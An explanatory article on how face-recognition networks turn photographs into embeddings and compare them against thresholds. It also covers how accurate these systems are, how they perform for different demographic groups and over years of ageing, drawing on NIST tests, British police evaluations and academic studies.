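# When a face-matching network and a human examiner disagree about identity

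## What does a face-matching network do when it reports "different people"?

A face-matching network is a neural network that turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers. A computer can then compare the lists from two photographs and report whether they show the same person. Phones unlock with these networks, border agencies use them to check travellers against their passports, and police forces use them to search photograph archives. People also do this job, some after long training, and sometimes a person and a network disagree about the same two photographs.

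Suppose a 41-year-old woman applies to renew her passport, and the photograph on file shows her at 19. An officer takes a new picture, and the system compares it with the old one and reports a non-match. The officer has good reason to think this is wrong, because both pictures show a small scar through the left eyebrow and a colleague went to school with the applicant. The colleague's memory played no part in the result, and the scar may have had little effect on it. Following the two photographs through the system helps show how much the result should worry the officer.

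### From a photograph to a list of numbers

A detector, usually a separate small network, finds the face in each picture and locates a few landmarks on it. In a step called alignment, software then rotates, scales and crops the picture so that the eyes, nose and mouth are always in the same places. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), which introduced one of the best-known training methods in the field, used five landmarks and a crop of 112 by 112 pixels. This is about 12,500 pixels in total, far fewer than in an ordinary passport photograph. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) describes a trend towards tighter crops and smaller images.

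Such a crop leaves out much of the hair and the outline of the head. *Head Similarity* (2026), which proposes a network for whole heads, treats hairstyle and head contour as extra cues that conventional systems lack. So an officer who recognises the applicant partly by the shape of her head is using information that alignment has largely removed from the image.

A computer stores the cropped picture as a grid of brightness values, or three grids if the picture is in colour. A convolutional layer places a small square of weights, often three by three, over one corner of the grid, multiplies each weight by the value under it, and adds up the nine products. It then moves the square along and repeats the sum until it has covered the picture. For example, a square might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. Over a patch of cheek with even brightness, the products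 cancel and the sum is 0. Where the left-hand pixels have a brightness of 40 and the right-hand ones 200, the sum is 3 × (200 − 40) = 480. This square therefore picks out vertical edges, and the layer's output is a new grid that shows where they are. A layer has many such squares, and the next layer applies its own squares to the resulting grids. After dozens of layers, a single value can depend on most of the face. The weights in all these squares are set by training.

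Deng and colleagues used convolutional networks with 50 and 100 layers, whose last step condensed each face into a list of 512 numbers called an embedding. An embedding can be treated as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions. Software rescales each arrow to length 1, so only its direction carries information.

None of the 512 numbers in the embedding measures a single feature, such as the width of the nose or the distance between the eyes. According to SWGDE's *Position on Facial Recognition and Facial Comparison*, a 2022 statement by a US working group on digital evidence, the patterns these systems use are affected by the eyes, nose and mouth but do not correspond one to one to them. Kim and colleagues add that the networks blend every visible cue, including scars, expression and age, into the same compact list, which makes it hard to work out what contributed to a given result. The officer's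 screen shows a non-match without the kind of reason a person would give, such as "the ears differ".

Many current systems replace the convolutional layers with a transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and compares all of them with one another from the start. A convolutional layer instead works outwards from small neighbourhoods. Kim and colleagues find neither design best for every task. The change matters little to the officer, because the output has the same form. *FaceLiVT* (2025), a transformer-type network for mobile phones, also takes aligned crops of 112 by 112 pixels and produces 512 numbers. In *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026), Dai, Taha and colleagues tested both types of model side by side and used the same formula to compare embeddings from each.

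### How training pulls one person's photographs together

The network learns its weights from a very large collection of photographs labelled by identity. The largest public collection that Kim and colleagues list has 42 million images of 2 million people. During training, the network keeps a reference direction, or centre, for each person in the collection. A formula called a loss function calculates how poorly each photograph's embedding lines up with the right person's centre, and training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce that number.

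An ordinary classification loss is content once a photograph lies clearly closer to its own centre than to anyone else's. That is too lenient for this job, since the network will later have to compare people who were not in the collection at all. A margin loss demands more. ArcFace, one of the margin losses that Kim and colleagues credit with most of the best recent results, adds a fixed angle *m* to the angle between the photograph and its own centre before it works out the loss:

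$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

Here θ_y is the angle between the photograph's embedding and the centre for the person it shows, the other θ_j are the angles to everyone else's centres, and *s* is a scaling constant. Deng and colleagues set *s* to 64 and *m* to 0.5 radians (about 28.6 degrees).

Suppose a photograph lies 40 degrees from its own centre and 60 degrees from the only rival centre. Without the margin, the cosines are 0.77 for the right person and 0.50 for the rival, so the loss is practically zero and training barely changes the weights. With the margin, the formula treats the 40 degrees as 68.6. The right person's cosine falls to 0.36, below the rival's 0.50, and the loss rises to nearly 9. The weights now have to change until the photograph comes within about 31 degrees of its own centre or the rival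 centre moves further away. Over millions of photographs, this draws each person's pictures into a tight cluster and opens gaps between the clusters.

In experiments by Deng and colleagues, the angle between a photograph and its own centre fell during training from about 90 degrees, as expected for random directions, to about 30. The effect carried over to new faces. In a standard test collection, after they removed anyone who also appeared in the training data, photographs lay on average 28 degrees from the middle of their own person's bundle, and the nearest neighbouring bundle was on average 67 degrees away.

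After training, developers discard the centres and keep only the part of the network that makes embeddings. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stress that such an algorithm has "no built-in notion of a particular person". The only information the system at the passport counter has about the applicant is two embeddings. Whether these point in the same direction depends on what the network learned from other people's photographs. A loss of this kind can teach it to place a face at nineteen close to the same face at forty-one only to the extent that the training collection contains pairs like that. Deng and colleagues observed that differences in age and pose widen the angle between the embeddings of two pictures of one person.

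### The score and the threshold

The system compares two embeddings by computing a similarity score, usually cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. If both arrows have length 1, the system can compute this by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A score of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

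Three numbers can stand in for 512. Let the embedding of today's photograph be **a** = (0.6, 0.8, 0), that of another recent photograph **b** = (0.8, 0.6, 0), and that of the old passport photograph **c** = (0, 0.6, 0.8). Each has length 1. Then

$$a \cdot b = 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0 = 0.96$$

$$a \cdot c = 0.6 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 0.48$$

The angles are about 16 and 61 degrees. The system answers the question of identity only when it compares a score with a threshold, and it reports a match if the score is at or above that threshold. The score for **a** and **c** is 0.48, so the system reports different people with a threshold of 0.50 and the same person with a threshold of 0.45, even though the photographs and the network haven't changed.

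The third pair, **b** and **c**, scores 0.36. At a threshold of 0.45, **a** matches both **b** and **c**, but **b** and **c** do not match each other. This would be impossible if a match meant identity, because if the woman in **a** is also the woman in **b** and the woman in **c**, then **b** and **c** show the same woman. It is possible with similarity, just as two towns can each lie within an hour of a third without lying within an hour of each other. Both a match and a non-match therefore describe how similar two images are.

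The choice of threshold is a policy decision. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides by the NIST scientist who leads much of the agency's testing, marks the answer "different person" with an asterisk and notes that the system's owner sets the threshold. Grother and colleagues point out that the vast majority of systems apply one fixed threshold to every comparison, whatever the camera, the lighting or the person.

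### Two error rates that pull against each other

A system can go wrong in two ways. A false non-match is a same-person pair that the system reports as different people, which is what the officer suspects. A false match is a different-person pair that it reports as one person. Testers measure both by running the system on pairs for which they know the truth. For a threshold *T*,

$$\text{FMR}(T) = \frac{\text{different-person pairs with score} \geq T}{\text{all different-person pairs}}$$

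$$\text{FNMR}(T) = \frac{\text{same-person pairs with score} < T}{\text{all same-person pairs}}$$

The false match rate (FMR) and the false non-match rate (FNMR) have different denominators, and neither is the share of "different people" results that are wrong. That share also depends on how many of the people who come to the counter are impostors.

In an invented example, ten same-person pairs score 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.79, 0.74, 0.70, 0.62, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.31, and ten different-person pairs score 0.52, 0.46, 0.33, 0.28, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10, 0.06, 0.02 and −0.05.

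| Threshold | False matches | FMR | False non-matches | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 0.45 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 0.50 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 0.60 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 3 of 10 | 30% |

When the threshold rises from 0.45 to 0.50, the only pairs whose result changes are those that score in between, and every one of them changes from match to non-match. For the different-person pair at 0.46 the change corrects an error. For the same-person pair at 0.48 it creates one. Raising the threshold can therefore never increase the FMR and can never reduce the FNMR. A better network pushes the two groups of scores apart and so makes the bargain cheaper, but wherever the groups overlap no threshold avoids both errors. (Real systems overlap far less than this table, and real error rates are far lower.)

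The owner usually starts by choosing a target FMR. In the procedure Dai and colleagues describe, the owner then scores a large number of different-person pairs, sorts the scores from highest to lowest, and sets the threshold at the score whose rank corresponds to the target. With ten million pairs and a target of one in a million, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. NIST reports its visa and border tests at that target.

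The woman at the counter was rejected because her two photographs fell below a similarity threshold set high enough to keep a handful of lookalike strangers apart. Those strangers were the most similar-looking in a test collection, and nobody based the threshold on how much a face changes in twenty-two years.

### What the two words on the screen leave out

When a face-matching network reports "different people", its calculation shows only that the score fell below the threshold. This is a weaker claim than the term "non-match" suggests. NIST's glossary entry *Match* defines a match as a decision stating that the two samples come from the same source, and gives non-match as its opposite. Read literally, a non-match would then state that the samples come from different sources.

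Many kinds of pairs can produce a "different people" result. Two strangers usually will, but so may two photographs of one person taken decades apart, or a sharp picture and a blurred one of the same person. A human examiner might answer "different" for the strangers and "I can't tell" for the blurred picture, but the system can give only two answers. *Demographic effects on estimates of automatic face recognition performance*, an older study, states the usual rule that a score above the threshold makes the pair an identity match and that "otherwise" the images count as non-matched identities. Uncertain cases fall under "otherwise", so they are reported as different people.

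Some systems can reject a poor picture before comparing it. Grother shows an optional quality check that does this and prompts for a new picture. Once both pictures pass, the comparison produces a score that falls on one side of the threshold or the other. An owner could set two thresholds and label scores between them "inconclusive", but a plain match/non-match display has no such category.

An officer who sees only "non-match" also can't tell how close the pair came to matching. Grother gives a real counterpart to the passport case. He ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through four algorithms. Two from 2024 and 2025 returned strong matches, with scores of 6803.72 and 0.4118. Two from 2014 failed to match the photographs, with scores of 2521 and 0.562. These scores can't be compared directly because each developer uses its own scale, so Grother lists the corresponding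 false match rate next to each one. One of the failures had a rate of 0.48, which means that nearly half of all different-person pairs would score at least as high, so the algorithm had found almost no resemblance. The other had a rate of 0.002. Only about one different-person pair in 500 would score that high, but the algorithm still reported no match because its threshold was stricter than that.

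Running the comparison again does not help either, because the same network returns the same score for the same two files. A different algorithm may well return a different answer, as one did for Lennon.

### Searches, examiners and the opposite conflict

The passport case is an example of verification, where the system compares one face with one claimed identity. In identification, the system compares a face with many stored ones to find out whose it is. Both follow the same steps up to the score, but identification needs a stricter threshold because every stored face is another chance of a false match. At an FMR of one in a million, a search through 12 million faces would produce about twelve false matches on average, if each stored face carried the same risk. Dai and colleagues say large searches may therefore need an FMR of one in a hundred million or lower. As a result, two photographs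 of one person can match at a counter but not in a search, even with the same network and score.

When a search misses a person, the system doesn't report "different people"; the person's name just doesn't come up. Grother gives the example of a search in which the best two candidates score 43.1 and 42.8. With the threshold at 45, the system returns nothing. When the investigator lowers it to 42, the system returns both candidates as leads. Police often set the threshold to zero, as Grother and colleagues describe, so that every search returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps fifty. With this setting, the network never rejects anyone outright, so the person reviewing the candidates has to do it.

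Who that person is varies a great deal. An examiner reports a reasoned opinion, with its strength on a standard scale, as SWGDE recommends. Examiners are trained to set aside their overall impression of a face and compare its individual features, according to *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026). Many of the people who check a system's results are reviewers, who have had no such training or have no time to apply it. The passport officer is probably a reviewer. The colleague from the next counter is neither an examiner nor a reviewer, but she knows the applicant, which is a different kind of evidence from any comparison of photographs.

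If the officer renews the passport despite the non-match, that is an override, a human decision that replaces the system's result. A person can also override a match, since the network may report one where the person sees two different people. Edakoth and colleagues studied this second kind of conflict. They showed 801 untrained reviewers pairs of strangers whom commercial algorithms had scored as matches, mixed with some same-person pairs. Unlike the algorithms, the reviewers could answer "I am not sure", which was the midpoint of a seven-point scale with absolute certainty at either end.

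The consequences of the two errors depend on the setting. Grother and colleagues observe that in verification, a false non-match is mostly an inconvenience to an honest user, while a false match lets an impostor in. In a search for people under a deportation order, a false match harms an innocent visitor, and a false non-match defeats the system's purpose. They add that a second attempt usually corrects a false non-match in verification. That is true of a phone, whose owner can try again in better light. The officer can retake today's picture as often as the queue allows, but can't retake the one of the nineteen-year-old.

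## How accurate are face-matching networks, and can the published figures be trusted?

The officer's suspicion is easier to judge if we know roughly how often these systems reject people who are who they say they are. NIST runs the main public test, which uses large collections of government photographs. Developers can submit new algorithms every three months. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a summary by a company with its own algorithm in the test, gives the standings on 19 October 2026, when NIST's table listed one algorithm from each of 451 developers. Below, "best" is the lowest false non-match rate (FNMR) among the developers and "median" is the middle result. The last column shows both rates multiplied by a million.

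| Photographs compared | FMR | Best FNMR | Median FNMR | False rejections per million same-person pairs (best / median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% | 1,400 / 7,800 |
| The same, with heads turned at least 45° apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% | 2,400 / 38,500 |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% | 2,800 / 47,000 |
| Border photo and kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% | 33,400 / 131,700 |
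| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% | 2,000 / 4,400 |
| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% | 1,900 / 6,100 |

The last row comes closest to the passport case, since mugshots are also posed, well-lit portraits. The median algorithm falsely rejects about six such pairs in a thousand, and the best one about two. The applicant's twenty-two-year gap is well past the twelve-year minimum, so her risk of false rejection is probably somewhat higher.

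Rates this small still produce many false rejections. An FNMR of 0.5%, which lies between the best and the median result for visa and border photos, means 5,000 false rejections among a million genuine travellers, or about two on a flight with 420 passengers. If the rejections were independent, only about one such flight in eight would board without any. An older NIST study also reported errors by flight, for systems that recognise boarding passengers by searching a database. With the most accurate algorithm and one stored picture of each passenger, the system recognised every passenger on 428 of 567 simulated flights.

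The 5,000 rejections may involve fewer than 5,000 people. A traveller whose passport photograph is a poor likeness may fail at every border, while most travellers never fail.

### One kind of photograph, one threshold

The median FNMR in the table runs from 0.44% to 13.17%, and much of that range comes from differences between the photographs. Visa photos are mostly sharp and frontal. An operator takes the border photos with a webcam, often in a hurry and sometimes against a bright background. Nobody supervises the kiosk photos, in which many heads tilt downwards and part of the face may be missing. The kiosk results are the worst, even though that test allows a false match rate (FMR) ten times higher than the tests on visa and border photos. Results from March 2023, which Neurotechnology keeps on the same page, vary just as widely. The best FNMR was 0.06% for pairs of visa photos and 2.93%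 for press-style pictures of people who were not posing, again with a higher FMR allowed for the harder pictures.

The rows also generally reflect different thresholds, because NIST (2026), in a report card on a single developer's algorithm, fixes the FMR separately for each collection of photographs. An agency that uses one threshold at both its counters and its kiosks should therefore not expect to get the figures in both rows. At a fixed threshold, NIST expects FNMR to vary between collections mainly because of image quality and ageing, and says that FMR may vary because of who is in the photographs.

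The false match rate (FMR) depends on which people are compared. For every test in the table, NIST left out pairs made up of a man and a woman. Including them would have added many comparisons but hardly any false matches. In a collection with equal numbers of men and women, the same system at the same threshold would then have had an FMR about half as large. Even comparing same-sex strangers is a mild test of security, because a real impostor can choose whose passport to borrow and may well choose a sister's.

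The best result also does not describe the system that a given agency has bought. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that in the March 2026 edition of NIST's results, the algorithm ranked 112th on pairs of border photos had an FNMR of 1.08%. That rank is respectable among more than 350 entries, but the rate means 10,800 false rejections per million, nearly four times as many as October's best. The best FNMR for visa and border photos improved only slightly between March 2023 and October 2026, from 0.16% to 0.14%.

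### When the test contains people from the training data

Figures from academic papers should be trusted less than NIST's. Researchers often train networks on photographs of celebrities gathered from the web and then test them on other collections of celebrities, so the same people can appear in both. Earlier work estimated that this overlap inflates verification accuracy by no more than about one percentage point. Dai and colleagues studied its effect on the false non-match rate (FNMR) at the strict thresholds that real systems use.

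The researchers first had to find the people who appeared in both the training and test collections. Using a network trained on other data, they searched their training collection, WebFace42M, which has about two million people, for each person in several test collections. A high similarity score alone is weak evidence of a match, because the best of two million candidates will look fairly similar to almost anyone. So they ran the same search for 4,000 people from WebFace42M with each person's own entry hidden, and set the cut-off at 0.52, a score that only one in a thousand of those searches exceeded.

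By this standard, 88.6% of the people in the MS1MV3 dataset were also in WebFace42M. So were 14.3% of the people in IJB-C, a widely used benchmark, although WebFace42M's makers had said they removed people who appeared in IJB-C. One annotator checked 100 of the IJB-C matches by eye. Many couldn't be judged because the training images were too poor (some were blank), but about 69% of the remaining matches were correct after weighting, which puts the real overlap near 10%.

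In their main experiment, Dai and colleagues tested a network trained on WebFace42M on everyone in MS1MV3. They then tested the same unchanged network after removing people who were also in WebFace42M and merging duplicate entries, which left 10,102 people.

| FMR | FNMR, everyone | FNMR, overlap removed | Increase | Part due to harder same-person pairs | Part due to the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
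| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% | 3.6 times | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% | 6.3 times | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.38% | 19.14% | 13.9 times | 3.4 | 4.1 |

At the strictest setting, a system that seemed to reject 14 genuine pairs in a thousand rejected 191 when it had not seen the people before. Multiplying the last two columns gives the increase. Part of the increase is unsurprising. Two photographs of the same person get lower scores when that person was not in the training data, and this made errors about 3.4 times as common at every setting.

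The rest comes from the threshold. Training with a margin loss pushes apart the network's representations of different people in the training data, so two of those people rarely get a high score when compared, even if they look alike. The effect is large only among the most similar pairs. Only one different-person pair in a million scored above 0.31 when both people were in the training data, compared with 0.53 when neither was. At one pair in a thousand, the corresponding scores were almost identical, at 0.149 and 0.150.

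A tester who wants a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million sets the threshold by those rare pairs. The threshold was 0.34 with everyone included and 0.53 without the overlapping people. A same-person pair that scores 0.45 is a match in the first test and a false non-match in the second. At an FMR of one in 10,000, the threshold moved by only 0.01, so the overlap has a larger effect at stricter settings.

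Dai and colleagues checked whether the smaller size of the test set explained the higher FNMR by drawing 20 random sets of the same size from the full collection. The FNMR at the strictest setting stayed between 1.24% and 1.87%. Merging duplicates without removing anyone lowered the FNMR slightly, so that was not the cause either. However, people who are missing from a collection of two million celebrities may be more obscure, with fewer, worse or wrongly labelled pictures, and might have been harder to match whatever the network's training. Retraining the network without the overlapping people would test this directly, but Dai and colleagues did not do so. A public network trained on a smaller part of the same data, and so probably on fewer of these people, showed an increase of 6.6 times instead of 13.9, which favours the overlap as the explanation.

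The exact factor is uncertain because its 95% interval runs from 11.5 to 17.2 and every measurement concerns overlap with one training collection. The steady growth from setting to setting is better supported, since all three networks in the study showed it. The size of one network's lead over another also changed across settings, with the larger network's advantage over the public one shrinking from 3.2 times fewer errors to 1.5 times fewer.

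### Too few strangers

A benchmark also needs enough different-person pairs to measure a very low false match rate (FMR). IJB-C has 15.6 million such comparisons, so an FMR of one in a million corresponds to about 15 false matches. These may not be independent evidence, because the comparisons involve only 3,531 people, and one person with a common sort of face may produce several false matches.

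Dai and colleagues measured how much this matters by repeatedly resampling the people in the benchmark and recording how far the estimated FMR varied. The effective number of comparisons is the number of fully independent ones that would have varied by the same amount:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{p(1-p)}{\text{Var}(\widehat{\text{FMR}})}$$

Here *p* is the true FMR, and the denominator is the variance of the estimate. At an FMR of one in a million, the formula gave 2.7 million independent comparisons, which would produce fewer than three false matches. A common rule of thumb requires ten, and a stricter one requires thirty. IJB-C can therefore support results at an FMR of one in 100,000 under the looser rule and one in 10,000 under the stricter one, but researchers regularly publish results on it at one in a million.

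As a replacement, Dai and colleagues assembled 150,000 people from WebFace42M whom their audit did not find in MS1MV3, and tested a network trained on MS1MV3. At an FMR of one in a million, the network's FNMR was 18.52% with four randomly chosen photographs of each person, but 0.85% with the first four in each person's folder, because the first pictures of a celebrity tend to resemble one another. The choice of photographs changed the error rate 22-fold, more than the overlap did.

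These results concern public benchmarks, so the factor of 13.9 can't be applied to NIST's error rates. NIST tests on visa, border and police photographs that developers can't download. In its 2018 report on a test with 26.6 million photographs, NIST said it had kept the collection from developers. Its collections are also large enough. Dai and colleagues calculate that a test needs at least 4,473 people to support an FMR of one in a million by the looser rule, and NIST's visa collection has more than 100,000. Edakoth and colleagues provide some outside support for the low error rates. They found an FNMR of 1% or less for four commercial algorithms on passport-style photographs, at every FMR from one in a thousand to one in a million. However, they had only about 2,000 people, too few to establish the strictest of those thresholds precisely.

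The audit matters more to an agency that tunes a network for itself. If the agency uses celebrities from the training data to set the threshold, it will set it too low. Fewer honest applicants will fail, but more strangers will match than the agency intended. Borrowing a threshold from a published paper is no safer, because a different face detector or crop changes the scores.

### Whose errors they are

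An average error rate across a million travellers does not show which 5,000 were rejected. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* measures differences between demographic groups separately for false matches and false non-matches, which have different causes.

False matches occur mainly because two people look alike, so they happen even with flawless photographs. False match rates differ between groups when an algorithm gives strangers from one group higher scores than strangers from another, which can happen if the training collection contained few people from the first group. A modest shift in scores can greatly increase errors. Suppose scores for pairs of different people in one group follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.07. A threshold of 0.28 is then four standard deviations above the mean, and about 3 pairs in 100,000 exceed it. If another group's scores have the same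 spread but a mean of 0.07, the threshold is only three standard deviations above the mean, and about 135 pairs in 100,000 exceed it, more than 40 times as many.

NIST looks for differences in the false match rate (FMR) between demographic groups by comparing good portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, with one fixed threshold for everybody. According to the NIST report card, the FMR is commonly higher for women than for men, and it tends to be higher for the oldest and youngest people than for those in between. It also tends to be higher when the two people come from the same region, and is often lowest for people from Eastern Europe.

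False non-matches depend much more on the photography. Too little light can underexpose a dark-skinned face, and too much can wash out a fair one. A camera that isn't adjusted for height photographs very tall people from below and very short people from above. NIST warns that poor pictures alone can make false non-match rates differ between groups. If the officer's camera underexposes dark skin, for example, dark-skinned applicants will fail to match more often even with an excellent network, and a better lamp may help them more than new software would. Reducing false matches between well-photographed strangers requires a better-trained algorithm or a stricter threshold.

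### Two police systems in Britain

The threshold can also determine which group the errors affect, as an official British test showed. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Cognitec algorithm that police used to search the Police National Database. It used pictures of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, from a collection made for the Metropolitan Police in 2022 to test another algorithm. It placed one picture of each volunteer among about 180,000 custody photographs, then searched with other pictures of the volunteers. It also ran 3,914 searches for people whose photographs were not in the set.

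With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. With the threshold at 0.9, no search returned a wrong person, but the share of searches that returned the right person fell to 91.9%. At 0.8, some searches returned wrong people, and this happened far more often for some groups than for others.

| Group | Searches returning a wrong person at threshold 0.8 | Right person missed at threshold 0.9 |
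|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 9% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2% |
| Black | 5.5% | 13% |

The left-hand column counts only searches for people who were not in the database. It is a rate per search, so it can't be compared directly with the FMR, which is a rate per comparison. The widest gap was between Black women and Black men, for whom 9.9% and 0.4% of such searches returned a wrong person. The stricter threshold of 0.9 eliminated the false matches and therefore these differences, but at that threshold Black people were missed most often and Asian people least often. White people had almost no false matches at 0.8 but were missed more often than Asian people at 0.9, so a group's ranking on one error doesn't reliably predict its ranking on the other.

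The order of the groups is more reliable than the exact percentages. The test included only 60 Black women, each searched about ten times, so a few women who closely resemble someone in the database could account for much of the 9.9%. The real database is also about a hundred times as large, so the same threshold would produce more false matches there.

Police run around 25,000 searches a month on some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The *Summary* reports that, at the setting police used, the algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of test searches where that person was present. It also reports that in "a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results. If everyone police searched for were in the database, a 1% miss rate would mean 250 misses a month. The Home Office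 says that a trained operator and an investigator must both review every possible match.

A setting that misses so few people must produce more false matches, and some police forces evidently preferred it. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police successfully lobbied to use a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

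The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the replacement made no errors of either kind on the same volunteers at any threshold between 3052 and 3981 (Idemia uses its own scale), and so showed no difference between groups. This is an impressive result, but a test of this size can't establish that the true error rate is zero. If the true rate were one wrong result in 1,300 searches, 3,914 independent searches would have about a 5% chance of producing none. The evidence here is weaker than that because the searches were not independent: they repeatedly involved the same 401 people.

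Differences appeared when the laboratory moved the threshold outside this range. At 7727, strict enough to miss 5% of people overall, the algorithm missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men. At 2010, lenient enough for 5% of searches to return a wrong person, the significant differences were by age, with the highest rate among people in their twenties. An owner can avoid both problems by keeping the threshold between 3052 and 3981, at least with photographs like the volunteers', which were in focus and had about 200 pixels between the eyes. Police often have to search with a frame from a doorbell camera or CCTV. The National Physical Laboratory cautions that image quality can shift the scores of both same-person and different-person pairs, so the threshold may need retuning for such pictures.

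## Why does a network separate two photographs of the same person?

A network hardly ever separates two photographs of the same person if the photographs are good enough. For *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ*, Schulz, Funk and colleagues (2025) photographed several hundred adults repeatedly over more than two and a half years at a German test centre, keeping the lighting, background and camera positions the same. A commercial algorithm compared 2,476 of the frontal pictures, all of neutral faces without glasses. It rejected none of the 41,600 same-person pairs and falsely matched 24 of about six million different-person pairs, and all 24 showed identical twins.

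With photographs taken outside a studio, a network can report "different people" for three reasons. The pictures may hold too little information, in which case the remedy is a new picture. The face may have changed since the first picture, in which case the remedy is a newer reference photograph. Or the pictures may really show two people, which may call for an investigation.

### Years between the photographs

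Ageing changes the texture of the skin, deepens its folds and loosens the tissue along the jaw. These changes shift the embedding a little and lower the score. *Ageing Drift in Binary Face Templates* (2025) measures the shift by shortening each embedding to a string of 64 or 128 bits and estimating how many bits flip per decade for each person.

In the German study, scores for same-person pairs drifted very little. They averaged 0.99 on the commercial algorithm's scale, against a threshold of 0.755, and by the third year had fallen by an average of only 0.016. They varied more from day to day than they drifted over the whole study. Some of the fall may not be due to ageing. At least a quarter of the first-year values seem to come from comparing a person's first picture with itself, which gives a fall of zero. Without those values, the average fall in the first year would already be about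 0.012, so most of the three-year fall seems to appear with any second picture, however recent.

If scores kept changing at the same rate, a typical score would take more than thirty years to reach the threshold, but three years of data are a poor basis for predicting how well an applicant will match a twenty-two-year-old photograph. Schulz and colleagues also fitted one line to everyone's scores together, and Grother warns against simple regressions of this kind because they ignore which measurements belong to the same person. If the volunteers who kept coming back had unusually stable faces, the line would be too flat. Scores from the free algorithms in the study also drifted noticeably faster than those from the commercial ones.

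NIST's tests cover longer gaps. In the mugshot results given earlier, the median algorithm missed about two more genuine pairs in a thousand when the photographs were at least twelve years apart, so a decade or so of adult ageing adds fairly few errors. Matching is much harder across the teenage years. Grother reports searches of 1.6 million border photographs with a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI. When the first photograph was taken in the early teens and the second ten years later, the algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men. Some other algorithms did much better, and accuracy was best between the ages of 30 and 60. The passport applicant, at 19, was past the ages with the most errors but still well below that range.

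### Growth in childhood

A child's face changes shape as well as texture, because the bones are growing. Two studies measured how often networks reject two photographs of the same child. *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age* (Singh, 2024) used pictures of 330 children taken every six months over eight years. *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers* (Hossain, Sumi and Schuckers, 2026) followed 30 younger children for about two years. The infant and toddler figures below come from MagFace, the network that did best overall.

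| Children | Gap between photographs | Same-person pairs rejected (FMR 1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 3 to 18 (Singh) | 2 years | 1.5% |
| | 4 years | 4.3% |
| | 6 years | 12.8% |
| | 8 years | 28.7% |
| First photographed under 6 months old (Hossain and colleagues) | up to 4 months | 69.3% |
| | 20 to 24 months | 85.1% |
| First photographed at 2½ to 3 years old (Hossain and colleagues) | up to 4 months | 35.3% |
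| | 20 to 24 months | 48.9% |

The false match rate behind these figures is a thousand times higher than the one NIST uses for visa photographs. A border system with a stricter threshold would reject more of these children.

Growth probably doesn't fully explain the infants' results. Many of them cried or moved while the photographer worked quickly with a hand-held camera. Pairs from a single visit, often near-duplicates, matched more than 90% of the time, but most pairs taken on different visits within four months failed to match. Differences in pose and expression between visits could explain a good part of this gap. With only 30 children, a few difficult ones could also change the percentages a lot.

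Networks have probably become better at matching photographs of a child taken years apart. *Longitudinal Study of Child Face Recognition* (2017) reported that about 27% of genuine pairs failed to match after three years. In the newer study, at the same false match rate, the failure rate took nearly eight years to reach that level, though the children and photographs were different.

Further training on children's faces seems to help. In *Mitigating Longitudinal Performance Degradation in Child Face Recognition Using Synthetic Data*, Hossain and Schuckers (2026) measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the FMR equals the FNMR. For MagFace as released, this rate rose from 1.18% for pictures taken six months apart to 2.49% for pictures taken three years apart. After further training on real photographs of other children, the rates were 0.73% and 1.83%. Adding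 3,500 computer-generated faces lowered them to 0.07% and 0.98%.

The reason for the second improvement is less clear. Hossain and Schuckers suggest that the artificial faces filled in ages missing from each child's real pictures. But they had deleted every artificial face that closely resembled a real child in the training set, so it is hard to see how the rest could show those children at other ages. The result also comes from only a fifth of the children in the collection. No border agency would accept an equal error rate of 2.49%, which means that about one stranger in forty would match.

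### Weight, pregnancy, illness and surgery

Weight change and pregnancy mostly alter the soft tissue of the cheeks, jaw and neck. They hardly change the spacing of the eyes, so one would expect the score to fall, but not sharply. The size of the effect is largely a guess. Grother's 2026 list of remaining errors includes very poor pictures, long-term ageing, children and injury, but not weight change or pregnancy. Their effects may be small, or they may be included in the figures for ageing. The German study is mildly reassuring, since some of its volunteers must have gained or lost weight in two and a half years and no pair of good frontal photographs failed to match.

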